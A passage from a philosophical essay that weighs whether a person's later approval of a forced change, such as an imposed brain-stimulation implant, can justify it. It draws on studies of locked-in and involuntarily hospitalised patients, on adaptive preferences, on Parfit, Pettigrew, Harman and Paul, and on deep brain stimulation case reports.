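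Most of the people they invited are missing from these figures. Seventy-seven did not reply, and the researchers excluded another 26 for incomplete answers. The excluded patients had less education and more pain than the others. The 47 happy patients were therefore only 28% of those invited, and nobody knows how the missing patients would have rated their lives. Patients also needed a caregiver's help to answer, which may have made them reluctant to complain. Bruno and colleagues think that most of these biases would make the patients seem happier than they were.

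Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013. Nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life, and their quality of life in 2013 was not correlated with how disabled they had been in 2007. This suggests that contentment can last, although only patients who survived the six years could take part in the second survey.

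Even among the happy patients in Bruno and colleagues' survey, only half wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Among the unhappy patients, 14% did. The researchers admit that this makes it harder to interpret what the happy patients meant. A person might find most days pleasant and still not value a longer life of the same kind. But only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia (7%) wanted it.

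### Psychiatric patients admitted against their will

Studies of psychiatric patients are closer to the woman's case, because hospitals admit some patients who object, and researchers can ask them later whether they still object. Some psychiatrists defend involuntary admission by arguing that patients will be grateful afterwards, which one of them called the "thank you" theory.

In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) studied whether patients at two hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia changed their minds about needing to be there. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission, 140 of whom were there involuntarily. Some weeks after discharge they interviewed 62% of them again, having failed to locate most of the others. Of the 64 re-interviewed patients who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital,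 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Among the involuntary patients who had first denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it.

Only nine of the 198 patients who had first said they needed hospital later said they hadn't. If people's answers had merely fluctuated, about as many should have switched in each direction. The patients did not become grateful, however, and they felt just as coerced as before and no more fairly treated. Gardner and colleagues suggest that some of them had mixed feelings from the start and found it easier to admit this once nobody was pressuring them.

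A much larger study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2010), covered eleven European countries. Patients rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). After one month, 55% rated it above the midpoint. After three months, 63% did, while 11% chose the midpoint and 27% rated it lower. The share above the midpoint at three months ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. Differences in the patients' diagnoses, initial symptoms and circumstances did not explain this variation.

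Again, most eligible patients never gave an answer. Of 4,651 patients, 728 had absconded or gone home before researchers could ask them to take part, 771 were too unwell and 826 refused. That left 2,326, of whom 1,497 rated their admission at three months. Only about a fifth of eligible patients are therefore known to have approved. In England, the patients the researchers missed were similar in age, sex and diagnosis to those they interviewed, but their opinions may have differed. People who run away from a hospital, or refuse to speak to researchers there, seem less likely to approve of their admission.

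Some of those who approved may have agreed with the admission all along. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* reports that nearly a third of involuntary patients in Norway said after admission that they had wanted to be in hospital. Approval may decline later. At the English site in the European study, 54% of patients approved after three months. In a linked study of English hospitals by Priebe and colleagues, which the Norwegian paper cites, 40% of those interviewed after a year felt their admission was justified.

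People can also accept that they needed treatment without being glad of it. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that two thirds of the patients in two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. Many of the patients interviewed for *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* later acknowledged that inpatient or compulsory treatment had been necessary, especially to improve their nutrition, but their overall view of it was negative.

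How the hospital treats people also seems to matter. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 57.7% of patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6% of the others. In interviews by Katsakou and others, patients who still thought their admission wrong said that less coercive help could have dealt with their problems. Some patients, though, found losing control a relief, including one who said "I really felt cared for" in *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*.

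Experiencing a policy doesn't always make people think better of it. In a Japanese survey, *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, former patients who had been hospitalised by order of a prefectural governor viewed such orders less favourably than other former patients did.

### Learning that a prediction was wrong

People sometimes come to endorse a change they opposed because they had wrongly predicted what it would be like. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people underestimate how well they will cope with misfortune, partly because they overlook their own ability to make the best of it. In a study they published with colleagues in 1998, assistant professors expected to be much less happy for years if they were refused a permanent post. But people who had been refused one in the previous five years were about as happy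 as those who had been given one.

Patients interviewed for *Postoperative wound infections after a proctectomy* had made a similar mistake. Before the operation, most of them had feared a colostomy more than anything else, but they found it easy to manage. They had also developed wound infections, though, so the colostomy may have seemed easy only by comparison.

This explanation is most convincing if someone recorded the person's prediction beforehand and she can now say what was wrong with it. If she learned something that mattered, telling other people the same thing in advance should also change some of their minds. She should also be willing to recommend the change to someone in her old position. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, put a similar question to nine involuntary patients with schizophrenia, asking them at discharge how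 they would react to a person in a condition like the one their own hospital chart described. Nine patients are too few to show how often people change their minds, but the question is useful because answering it requires patients to consider their earlier state from outside.

A person who mispredicted her feelings may still have been right about what she valued. For example, a patient's discovery that he can be cheerful on dialysis doesn't show that he never cared about having healthy kidneys.

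### Adapting what one wants to what one can have

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get, usually without noticing. He distinguished this from learning. A woman who moves from the country to the city may come to prefer the city because she now knows both. If so, she should still prefer it after moving back, whereas if she had only adapted, her preference should change again.

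Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy locked-in patients may have changed their needs and values, while the unhappy ones couldn't let go of those from their previous lives. Some cancer patients describe such a change. One patient in *Resilience and vulnerability of post-ostomy patients with early-onset colorectal cancer* used to be "all about work" but now wanted to spend time with family and friends. Perhaps the illness made a demanding career impossible and the patient stopped wanting one. Or the patient may have learned from the illness how much those people mattered. To tell which, one would have to see what the patient did if the old career became possible again.

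*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have treated adaptation too much like sensory adjustment, such as our eyes getting used to the dark. A patient who no longer notices her stoma may have adapted in roughly that way, but one who sets herself new goals has done something different.

Elster's explanation is less plausible when the old option is still available and the person turns it down. *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients* quotes a patient who could have had his stoma surgically reversed but preferred "to stay as I am". His surgeon could not guarantee the result, which gave him another reason for caution, but he wasn't simply pretending not to want something he couldn't have. The colostomy patients who would have given up years of their lives for perfect health had not fully adapted their wants to their condition.

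### Justifying what one has done or cannot undo

According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their opinions, and may change their opinions to fit. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do dull tasks and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students paid $20 did, apparently because $1 gave them less of an excuse for lying.

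More recent evidence is less favourable to cognitive dissonance theory. In a replication published in 2024, nearly forty laboratories asked students to write essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that students who were told they could refuse would change their opinions more than those who had no choice, but the replication found no clear difference.

People will also defend choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Most failed to notice the switch, and some gave reasons that were true only of the rejected face. The researchers called this choice blindness. It shows that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in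 their choice, though people care much less about a stranger's face than about how they live.

If people make peace with what they can't undo, they should adapt better to permanent changes than to temporary ones. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this by following patients for six months, starting a week after their colostomies. As they had predicted, patients with permanent colostomies adapted, while those whose colostomies might be reversible did not. Yet some patients quoted in *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients* said they coped because their stomas were temporary. Both can be true, since expecting an inconvenience to end makes it easier to bear but leaves little reason to get used to it. The patients with permanent colostomies might also have changed what they wanted without justifying anything.

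Gardner and colleagues' results partly fit the idea that people justify their own decisions. Among patients who first denied needing hospital, 13 of the 18 (72%) who didn't feel coerced later changed their minds, compared with 20 of the 45 (44%) who felt coerced. The patients who didn't feel coerced may have wanted to justify going in, but they may also have been half persuaded already.

### Changing how a person judges

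A change can also affect the abilities a person uses to judge it. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* points out that patients may use different standards to evaluate their lives after an injury. Intoxication, psychosis and electrodes in the reward system can also affect people's judgement.

Such a change may be an improvement. Involuntary treatment rests on the assumption that acute illness prevents some patients from recognising that they need care. If that is right, patients who later endorse their treatment have recovered their judgement. The studies give this only limited support. Gardner and colleagues found that patients who changed their minds had been no more severely ill on admission than those who didn't. Priebe and colleagues also found no link between patients' initial symptoms and their later views, after allowing for other factors. But it would be more informative to know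 how far each patient had recovered by the later interview.

If a person's approval comes from a change in how she judges, we might expect it to disappear when the cause of that change is removed. It might also extend to things she has no new reason to approve of. Gardner and colleagues reasoned similarly that if treatment had only improved the patients' moods, the patients would have viewed everything about their admission more favourably. They remained just as critical of the coercion, so a better mood probably doesn't explain why they came to think they had needed hospital.

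### What could explain the woman's change of mind

Premise 4 of the argument from satisfaction is that the woman valued the stimulation all along and refused it because of a mistaken prediction. This requires her to have changed her mind because she learned something. If she has instead adapted to her situation, is justifying her own behaviour or judges differently because of the current, she may really prefer the implant now, but that doesn't show that she preferred it before.

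When she refused the implant, she already knew that the current would feel wonderful. She refused because of her daughter and her business, but she may have been wrong about what she would lose. Perhaps she expected to lose interest in her daughter, but now finds that she still reads to her every evening. Her refusal would then have rested partly on a mistake, like the fears of the patients who dreaded a colostomy. Even so, she would have learned only that she could have the implant and still look after her daughter, not that she had always cared more about pleasure.

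Sour grapes are a poor explanation at first, because the surgeon is offering to remove the device. They become more plausible if her business closes and her daughter settles in with her grandparents. She would then have less to go back to, and might persuade herself that she didn't miss what she had lost.

Someone else put the implant in, so she doesn't need to justify having it. But she chooses to keep it each time the surgeon offers to take it out, and she may feel some pressure to defend that choice. If we ask why she keeps it, she will probably have an answer, though the choice blindness experiments suggest that even a sincere answer might not give her real reason.

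The most natural reading of the case is that the current has changed how she judges. It acts on her brain's reward system, which helps determine what she wants, and it is still running when she compares her two lives. A colostomy doesn't affect a patient's judgement this directly.

An investigator could ask her what she thinks of whoever had her implanted against her will. If she enjoys the current but is still angry about the operation, she is like the psychiatric patients who thought they had needed hospital but still resented the coercion. Her anger would suggest that she can still judge some things independently of how the current makes her feel. If she says the operation was perfectly acceptable, the current is probably affecting that judgement too.

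### Is there a sharp line between learning and alteration?

A defender of premise 4 could object that learning and being altered are not really different. The best argument for this is something like the following:

1. All learning changes the brain, and learning what a pleasure is like often changes what a person wants.
2. Some things can be learned only by changing in this way. A woman who finds opera tedious may love it after fifty performances. She has found out what it has to offer, but she has also become someone who enjoys it, and it may be impossible to separate the two.
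3. We can imagine a series of small steps from her case to the woman with the implant. First she takes a drug that helps her concentrate on the music, then one that makes each performance more pleasant. Next an electrode replaces the drug, and finally it provides the pleasure without any music. At no single step does learning clearly stop and alteration begin.

Therefore we have no principled reason to say that the opera lover learned something and the woman with the implant was merely altered.

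*The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* (Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu, 2015) describes evidence that some patients with anorexia want food without being aware of it. Researchers infer this from how quickly the patients react when choosing between foods. If stimulation made a patient conscious of this want, it could in a sense show her what she already wanted. But it might also give her a want she never had before. Two patients could therefore both eat more and approve of the treatment equally, even though only one had discovered something about herself.

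The argument shows that the line is blurred, but there can still be a difference between the two sides. Some men are clearly bald, even though no single hair separates bald men from the rest. How we judge the woman's case should therefore depend on how close it is to the blurred part of the line.

Maslen and colleagues discuss a reason to think the comparison between learning to love opera and being stimulated by an electrode isn't very close. The ethicists Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer argue that people are passive when an intervention acts directly on their brains, and can't think about the changes as they happen and accept only some of them. An opera-goer can come to love Verdi, go on disliking Wagner and give up whenever she likes. By the last step in the series, there is no music left for her to learn about, only the feeling the electrode produces. Maslen and colleagues broadly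 agree, but think stimulation could sometimes give people more control over their lives, for instance by helping them resist a compulsion.

Another possible test is whether the person understands how she came by her new preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that covert influences are wrong because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this view, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable. The woman knows about the implant, so its influence isn't covert. But knowing what caused a preference doesn't mean one acquired it by learning. A smoker can know exactly how nicotine produces her cravings and still have them.

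The woman has surely learned what constant bliss is like. She could remember at least some of this if someone switched off the current, much as the man in Tübingen remembered 4 volts when he asked for more at 3. If her preference also outlasted the current, that would be some evidence that it came from what she learned, whereas if it disappeared, learning would explain very little of it. But even a lasting preference wouldn't prove that it came from learning, because people who have given up smoking can crave cigarettes for years, and a month of stimulation might also have a lasting effect on what she wants.

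## Whether the earlier or the later judgement counts

Suppose the woman's values really changed. Before the operation she cared more about her daughter and her business than about any amount of pleasure, and now she cares more about the stimulation. She made no mistake on either occasion. Premise 4 of the argument from satisfaction is then false, because she did not value the stimulation all along. But people who agree on this can still disagree about whether her approval justifies the operation and whether the surgeon should now remove the implant.

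### The case for the earlier self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the older man as someone else.

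Years later, the middle-aged man asks her to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit thought the wife might reasonably believe that only the young man, whom she can no longer ask, could release her.

The nobleman wants the peasants to have the land, regardless of how he will feel about it later. Similarly, the woman refused because she wanted to bring up her daughter.

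Her earlier judgement has another advantage, because the wired woman doesn't exist yet when someone decides whether to operate. In an online discussion of forced wireheading, one participant contrasted this with drinking during pregnancy. A pregnant woman who drinks heavily may harm a child who will be born anyway, and whose wishes brain damage will make harder to fulfil. But if nobody puts the implant in, no contented wirehead will ever exist to miss it.

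This answers the objection that we ought to care about our future desires as well as our present ones. Someone who isn't thirsty now still has a reason to pack water for tomorrow's walk. Parfit thought that subjectivism, the view that our reasons come from our desires, could not explain such reasons. Shemmer writes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that some subjectivists reply that only present desires are fundamental sources of reasons. We can side with the woman's earlier self without going that far, because the walker will be thirsty whatever she decides, whereas the woman will want the current only if somebody gives it to her.

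But the young nobleman is easy to side with because most readers like his ideals. A young reactionary might instead make his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. If he had a change of heart at forty, few people would tell her to keep her promise. Our reaction to the original story may therefore show only that we prefer generosity to greed.

The older nobleman could also use the young man's reasoning in his own favour. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argued that a person's psychological connections to his earlier self can be stronger or weaker, and that his past commitments bind him less when those connections are weak. If the older man is someone else, he never agreed to give his land away. But his wife did make a promise, and she may still owe it to the young man to keep it.

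### The case for the later self

Whoever is there after the operation has to live with the result. Most of us accept that people may change their minds about their own lives, even if they once swore they never would. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, point out that in law, too, an earlier decision about medical treatment cannot bind a patient who is still capable of deciding. If a man has said for years that he would never accept a stoma, but agrees to one on the morning of surgery, his surgeon will go by what he says that morning.

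But if the later judgement always counts, anyone who can change a person's values can give himself permission to do so. Whoever put the implant in could cite the woman's approval. With a slightly different device, he could have made her approve of giving him her savings. We can't use her later approval to decide whether to operate if the operation itself guarantees that approval.

Removing the implant is a different decision from putting it in. Before the operation, leaving the woman alone frustrated nobody's preferences. She now objects to brain surgery, so operating on her would frustrate hers. We can therefore consistently believe that nobody should have put the implant in and that nobody may now take it out by force. Similarly, someone can condemn a forced adoption and still hesitate to send a ten-year-old back to parents she doesn't remember. Leaving the implant in gives the person who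 did wrong what he wanted, which is hard to accept, but the woman would bear the burden of putting it right.

### Giving both selves a say

Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that people's values do sometimes change. For example, a person's present values might favour staying childless, while the values they would have as a parent favour adopting a child. Pettigrew treats the person as a group whose members disagree, and argues that they should choose by combining the values of their past, present and future selves.

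To see how this could work, suppose that before the operation the woman rates her old life at 9 and life with the implant at 2. Afterwards she rates her old life at 3 and the implant at 10. If her earlier self has weight w and her later self has the remaining 1 − w, the combined scores are

implant: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

old life: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w.

With equal weights, both lives score 6. Her old life scores higher if the earlier self gets slightly more weight, and life with the implant scores higher if the later self does. So the method can't settle the case until we have an independent reason to choose the weights.

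We also have to decide which selves to include. The calculation includes the wired woman's rating of a life in which she would never exist. If we count only the selves who would exist under each option, the woman who keeps her old life goes on rating it at 9. The implant then wins only if 10 − 8w is more than 9, which means that w, the weight given to her earlier self, must be less than one eighth.

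Even so, a more powerful device could change the result. If it made the wired woman rate her life at 100, the weighted average would favour the implant unless her earlier judgement had about 93% of the weight. But the bliss may have changed how she uses the scale, so that her 100 doesn't mean the same as her earlier 9. If so, the weighted average needs a common scale that nobody has found.

Pettigrew's method is most attractive when someone is deciding about her own future. Pettigrew can ask himself how much weight to give the values he would have as a parent. The woman could also take her future contentment into account, and she refused the operation. Someone else who repeats the weighing and operates on her isn't helping her earlier and later selves reach an agreement.

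### What would survive reflection

We could instead disregard any judgement that would not survive informed and careful reflection. That would rule out a refusal based on a false belief that the implant causes strokes. It would also rule out approval that vanished as soon as the woman remembered her business was failing.

But people have to reflect from some starting point. A woman who starts from love of her daughter and a woman who starts from love of the current could both know all the facts, reason perfectly and still disagree. We would also have to decide whether the wired woman should reflect with the device on. She will judge by something like her old standards if we switch it off, and by her new ones if we leave it on. The proposal works well when someone has made a mistake, but we are supposing that she hasn't.

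### Whether the change replaces the person

Some people think it is a mistake to ask which self should decide, because only one of the two selves is the woman. The participant who brought up drinking during pregnancy also argued that changing someone's preferences so radically is essentially the same as killing her and replacing her with someone else. If so, the contentment in the story is another person's and is no evidence about the woman who refused.

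In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) answer a similar worry about psychiatric patients treated with brain electrodes. They distinguish numerical identity, which is being the same person, from narrative identity, which includes someone's values, social roles, habits and understanding of her own life. Electrodes can change a patient's narrative identity without turning her into someone else. Almost everyone has to revise their narrative identity at some point, for instance after a divorce or the death of a partner.

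The woman also seems to have survived the change. She recognises her daughter, remembers refusing the implant and still owes the bank money. If the implant had literally killed her, removing it would kill the person who is there now, so the objection would count against removing it as much as against installing it. And if her old values returned an hour after someone switched the device off, we would have to say that she had come back to life.

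A milder version is more plausible. If a person's earlier and later selves can be more or less closely connected, the wired woman may be the same person as the woman who refused, but only weakly connected to her. Her contentment would then compensate less for what her earlier self lost.

Leentjens and colleagues think the ethical question is whether patients experience such changes as disruptive or liberating. That is a sensible question for a patient whose compulsions have stopped. But the woman would presumably call her change liberating because the current makes it feel that way, so her answer would be another report of satisfaction.

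### "I'll be glad I did it"

Someone considering an implant might reason that she should get it because she will be glad of it afterwards. This kind of reasoning is common and often sensible. For example, a student who doesn't feel like revising can tell himself that he'll be glad later if he does.

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it" can fail even when the later gladness is reasonable. One of her cases is a fifteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby now, although it would be much better for her and for her child if she waited. She knows that if she has a baby now, she will love him and be glad she had him. Her gladness will be reasonable, because parents should be glad that the children they love exist, but it gives her no reason to have a baby now.

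In another of Harman's cases, the parents of a deaf baby could give him hearing. They might reason that if they leave him deaf, they will love him as he is and he will grow up with a life he wouldn't want to exchange, so they will be glad they did nothing. Many deaf people would dispute that hearing is better, but the parents' prediction could be true even if it is, so the prediction can't justify leaving him deaf.

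A student who decides to revise because he will be glad he did reasons better than a girl who decides to have a child now for the same reason. The student will be sorry if he doesn't revise, but if the girl waits, she will have a different child at twenty-five and be just as glad of that one. Each choice would lead her to approve of it, so she can't use her future gladness to choose between them.

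The woman's choice is more like the girl's than the student's. She is glad to have the implant, but without it she would have gone on bringing up her daughter, and would probably have been glad of that. The girl's gladness is also easier to defend than the woman's, because the girl would be glad about a particular child who deserves her love, while the woman is glad about a feeling. So if even the girl's gladness is no reason to have had the baby early, the woman's is hardly a reason to have had the implant.

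### Choosing a life one can't imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagined that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already become vampires, and they say that their new lives are wonderful, that they would never go back, and that you can't understand what it is like until you become one. As Pugh (2019) explains in *No going back*, Paul calls an experience transformative if it is both radically new to a person and changes her fundamentally. Paul argued that you can't choose rationally by imagining how each life would feel to you, because you can't imagine life as a vampire. You might instead decide based on whether you want to find out what you would become.

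Paul applied the same argument to having a first child. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that people can imagine pregnancy and parenthood beforehand, and that even if they couldn't, a woman could rely on what parents tell her. Harman considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their own children exist. The vampires are worse witnesses than parents, because becoming vampires changed what they care about and you can't ask anyone who has changed back.

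By Paul's argument, the woman couldn't have known what constant bliss was like when she refused it, and any other patients of the surgeon could only have assured her that it was wonderful. But she knew quite a lot about what a life of constant bliss would leave out. Similarly, someone can refuse to become a vampire because they don't want to drink blood, however good it tastes to vampires.

A device that a person can switch off may get around part of the problem. Pugh argues that electrodes can let patients find out what a transformed state is like without committing to it permanently, whereas surgery that destroys brain tissue can't. But patients would still have to choose whether to make their decision while the device is on or after it has been switched off.

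### Each state approves of itself

Suppose that the woman approves of having the implant while the current is on, and approves of its removal once it is out. A rule that permits any change she will endorse afterwards would then permit a surgeon both to put the implant in and to take it out. She would endorse whichever change came last, so we can't use her endorsement to decide which state she should be in.

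Maslen and colleagues describe an imaginary patient with anorexia who agrees to have her brain stimulated. While the current is on, she sincerely welcomes her new desires and asks for more. When the effect wears off, she is sincerely horrified by the changes and withdraws her consent.

Ordinary influences can cause the same problem. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may nudge people towards choices that are better "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes Paul and Sunstein's objection that people may call a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it led them into an experience that changed their values. For instance, if a government campaign persuades a couple to have a child, they might approve of the campaign because they are now parents.

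Meier and D'Sa propose ways of handling such conflicts in patients with brain electrodes. They imagine Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that will make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and prefers a harder operation that might remove the cancer. In both states, she understands her options well enough for her decision to count legally.

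The woman's doctors could follow the decision she makes in her usual state, her latest decision or her earliest, but none of these rules helps much. Her usual state was unwired when she refused, and will be wired if the implant stays in long enough. Following her latest or earliest decision would simply favour one of her selves over the other.

Someone could also record Ruth's reasons in each state and play them back to her in the other. She might learn something from hearing herself explain why she had refused. But she would be judging that recording with the current on, so a fair test would also require switching it off and playing her the reasons she gave while wired. If she still gave two different answers, Meier and D'Sa say, she would have "no neutral first-personal viewpoint" from which to decide, because the device is always either on or off.

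The remaining suggestion is to change what the doctors offer until the patient chooses the same thing in both states. The woman might accept, both wired and unwired, an implant that ran for two hours after her daughter had gone to bed. She would then be something like Smart's electrode operator, who does a full day's work before an evening of electrical stimulation. This might not be possible, since the wired woman may want stimulation all day or not at all, but it's the only one of the five strategies that would remove the disagreement.

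The two judgements may also be less symmetrical than they look. Meier and D'Sa note that switching a device off never quite returns patients to their earlier condition, because they remember what happened while it was on. A woman who has had the implant and lost it knows more than she did when she first refused. If she still asked for it back once any withdrawal had passed, her approval would no longer depend on whether she had it.

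### The man who could be mobile or lucid

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a real case of this problem in a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons put electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, the stimulation was making him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance, ran up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent.

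When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. No setting in between gave him both a clear mind and a usable body. He could live in a nursing home, lucid but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks.

After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors let him decide while he was not being stimulated, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose the stimulation, and the doctors had him legally committed to a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

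The patient was competent when he chose a life in which he would not be. He handed control of his life to a later self whose judgement he had reason to distrust, whereas the nobleman tried to stop his later self from having his way. Pugh points out that the patient already knew what it was like to be severely disabled and what it was like to be manic. He was therefore better informed than someone deciding about a single irreversible operation.

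The patient's choice doesn't necessarily mean he approved of the mania. He may have disliked the idea of being manic but accepted it so that he could move. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt more like himself with the stimulation on and found life without it alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it is based on her interpretation of the case, not on anything the patient said.

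His condition also put pressure on his choice when he was lucid. He was bedridden, and someone in that position may accept almost anything that gets him out of it. The doctors had a good reason to ask him then, since mania had impaired his judgement. But they could not have asked him when he was neither manic nor bedridden, because no stimulator setting produced that state.

The Dutch patient was choosing between two bad conditions, but the woman has no such excuse for accepting the current, because nothing was wrong with her life before the operation. Still, if his doctors were right to go by what he wanted when his judgement was sound, the same reasoning would favour her refusal, provided that the current has impaired her judgement as mania impaired his. People would disagree about whether it has.

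### Directives written to bind a later self

Suppose the woman had signed a statement beforehand saying that if anyone ever wired her, doctors should remove the device, even if she objected by then. Advance directives usually take effect when a patient can no longer make her own decisions, so whether hers would bind her doctors depends on whether she can still make them.

Under the Mental Capacity Act, which covers England and Wales, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The woman could probably do most of this easily. She can explain what the device does and what she gave up for it. If she can also weigh these facts, she could legally overrule her directive. A lawyer defending the directive would have to argue that the current stops her from weighing anything against it. Meier and D'Sa warn against assuming this of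 everyone with a stimulator, because doctors would then ignore many patients who are able to decide.

Philosophers have discussed a similar conflict in people with dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin considered Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches and carried mystery novels around, though she read pages from them at random. Dworkin supposed that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed the disease. He thought doctors should follow it, because the earlier Margo could judge what kind of life she wanted as a whole and the later Margo no longer could. Rebecca Dresser objected that doctors would be letting a contented woman die for the sake of values she no longer had.

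The woman's directive would take less from her later self than Margo's would, since she would lose the current but keep her life. Margo's doctors can also assume that she will never again hold the values in her directive, whereas the woman may recover hers within a few days and be grateful. But Dworkin's reason for favouring the earlier Margo may not apply to the wired woman, because she can still consider her life as a whole and judges it differently from her earlier self.

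### Whether a stimulated desire can be the patient's own

Even if the woman's present wish came from the electrode, that may not be a reason to disregard it as not really hers. Maslen and colleagues examine this question for patients with anorexia. According to one group of theories, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. According to another, she must also judge that what she desires is worth having. A desire produced by an electrode could meet either set of conditions.

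Maslen and colleagues describe a patient who has decided that she would rather live than be thin, but can't bring herself to eat. If stimulation made her want food, it would help her act on that decision. Another patient still thinks being thin is worth more than being healthy. If stimulation made her want to eat but left that judgement alone, she would gain weight and hate it. Some researchers have warned that this could leave patients in a "psychological hell", although nobody had reported such a case when Maslen and colleagues were writing.

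So the same desire, from the same device, can serve one patient's values and undermine another's. The woman's case is harder because her implant changed both what she wants and what she thinks is worth having. Her desires therefore agree with her judgement, and she passes both tests, but only because the current changed the judgement that the tests rely on.

Maslen and colleagues worry less about stimulation that only helps a patient resist a compulsion, because she still decides whether to resist. If the woman's device had let her ignore the current whenever her daughter needed her, we would have much less reason to doubt her approval.

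Patients don't always have a clear true self for doctors to consult. One patient with anorexia told interviewers that her illness was "just a part of me now" and that she couldn't give it up even by magic. Maslen and colleagues argue that dismissing such a view as a symptom is circular, because valuing thinness so highly is part of how doctors diagnose anorexia. Meier and D'Sa add that a stimulator may also become part of a patient's identity over time, so the wishes she expresses with it on may sometimes be the authentic ones.

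Maslen and colleagues therefore reject the search for a true self, and advise doctors to look at how stable a patient's preferences are over time, both on and off stimulation. Stability is a better guide than any single answer. If the woman's preferences were equally stable in each state, though, the symmetry problem would remain.

### Tests for a legitimate change

People who try to distinguish good changes of values from bad ones usually mention consent beforehand, a process that is open to reasons, approval both before and after the change, or reversibility. We can test these criteria on changes that most people accept. One man drank heavily, went to a clinic only because a court ordered it, and is now glad to be sober. A woman who had never wanted children became pregnant by accident, decided to have the baby, and now wouldn't be without her son.

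Consent matters a great deal to whether someone has wronged a person, but much less to whether her new values are her own. Like the wirehead, the drinker never consented, and the mother didn't choose to become pregnant, yet hardly anyone would conclude that his sobriety or her love for her son isn't genuine. Even if a volunteer studied the implant for years before choosing it, we could still ask whether she or the current was responsible for her later approval.

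Requiring a process that is open to reasons seems more promising. The clinic may have reasoned with the drinker, and being sober certainly helped him to think, whereas nobody reasoned with the wirehead. But nobody argued the mother into loving her son either. She came to love him over several weeks of holding him and getting up at night. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that our values can change because of outside forces, because of something within us, or for no particular reason. If we accepted only changes that came from good arguments, most people would have to disown much of what they care about.

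The test works better if we apply it to the values a person ends up with. The mother can see what she has given up for her son, and if she learned that he would be far better off living with his father, that would matter a great deal to her. The drinker can say what sobriety has given him, and would be worried if it stopped him from looking after his children. If the wirehead could not see anything that happened to her daughter as a reason against the current, her new preference differs from the mother's and the drinker's in an important way.

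The test of whether a person approves of a change both before and after it works best for the drinker. Even while he was drinking, he probably had mornings when he wanted to stop, and if he relapsed he would probably regret it. He therefore favours sobriety in both states, so the symmetry problem doesn't arise. The mother fails the test because, before her pregnancy, she would have rejected the life she now loves, and she might have been equally content without her son. Approval both before and after is good evidence in favour of a change, but we can't require it of every change.

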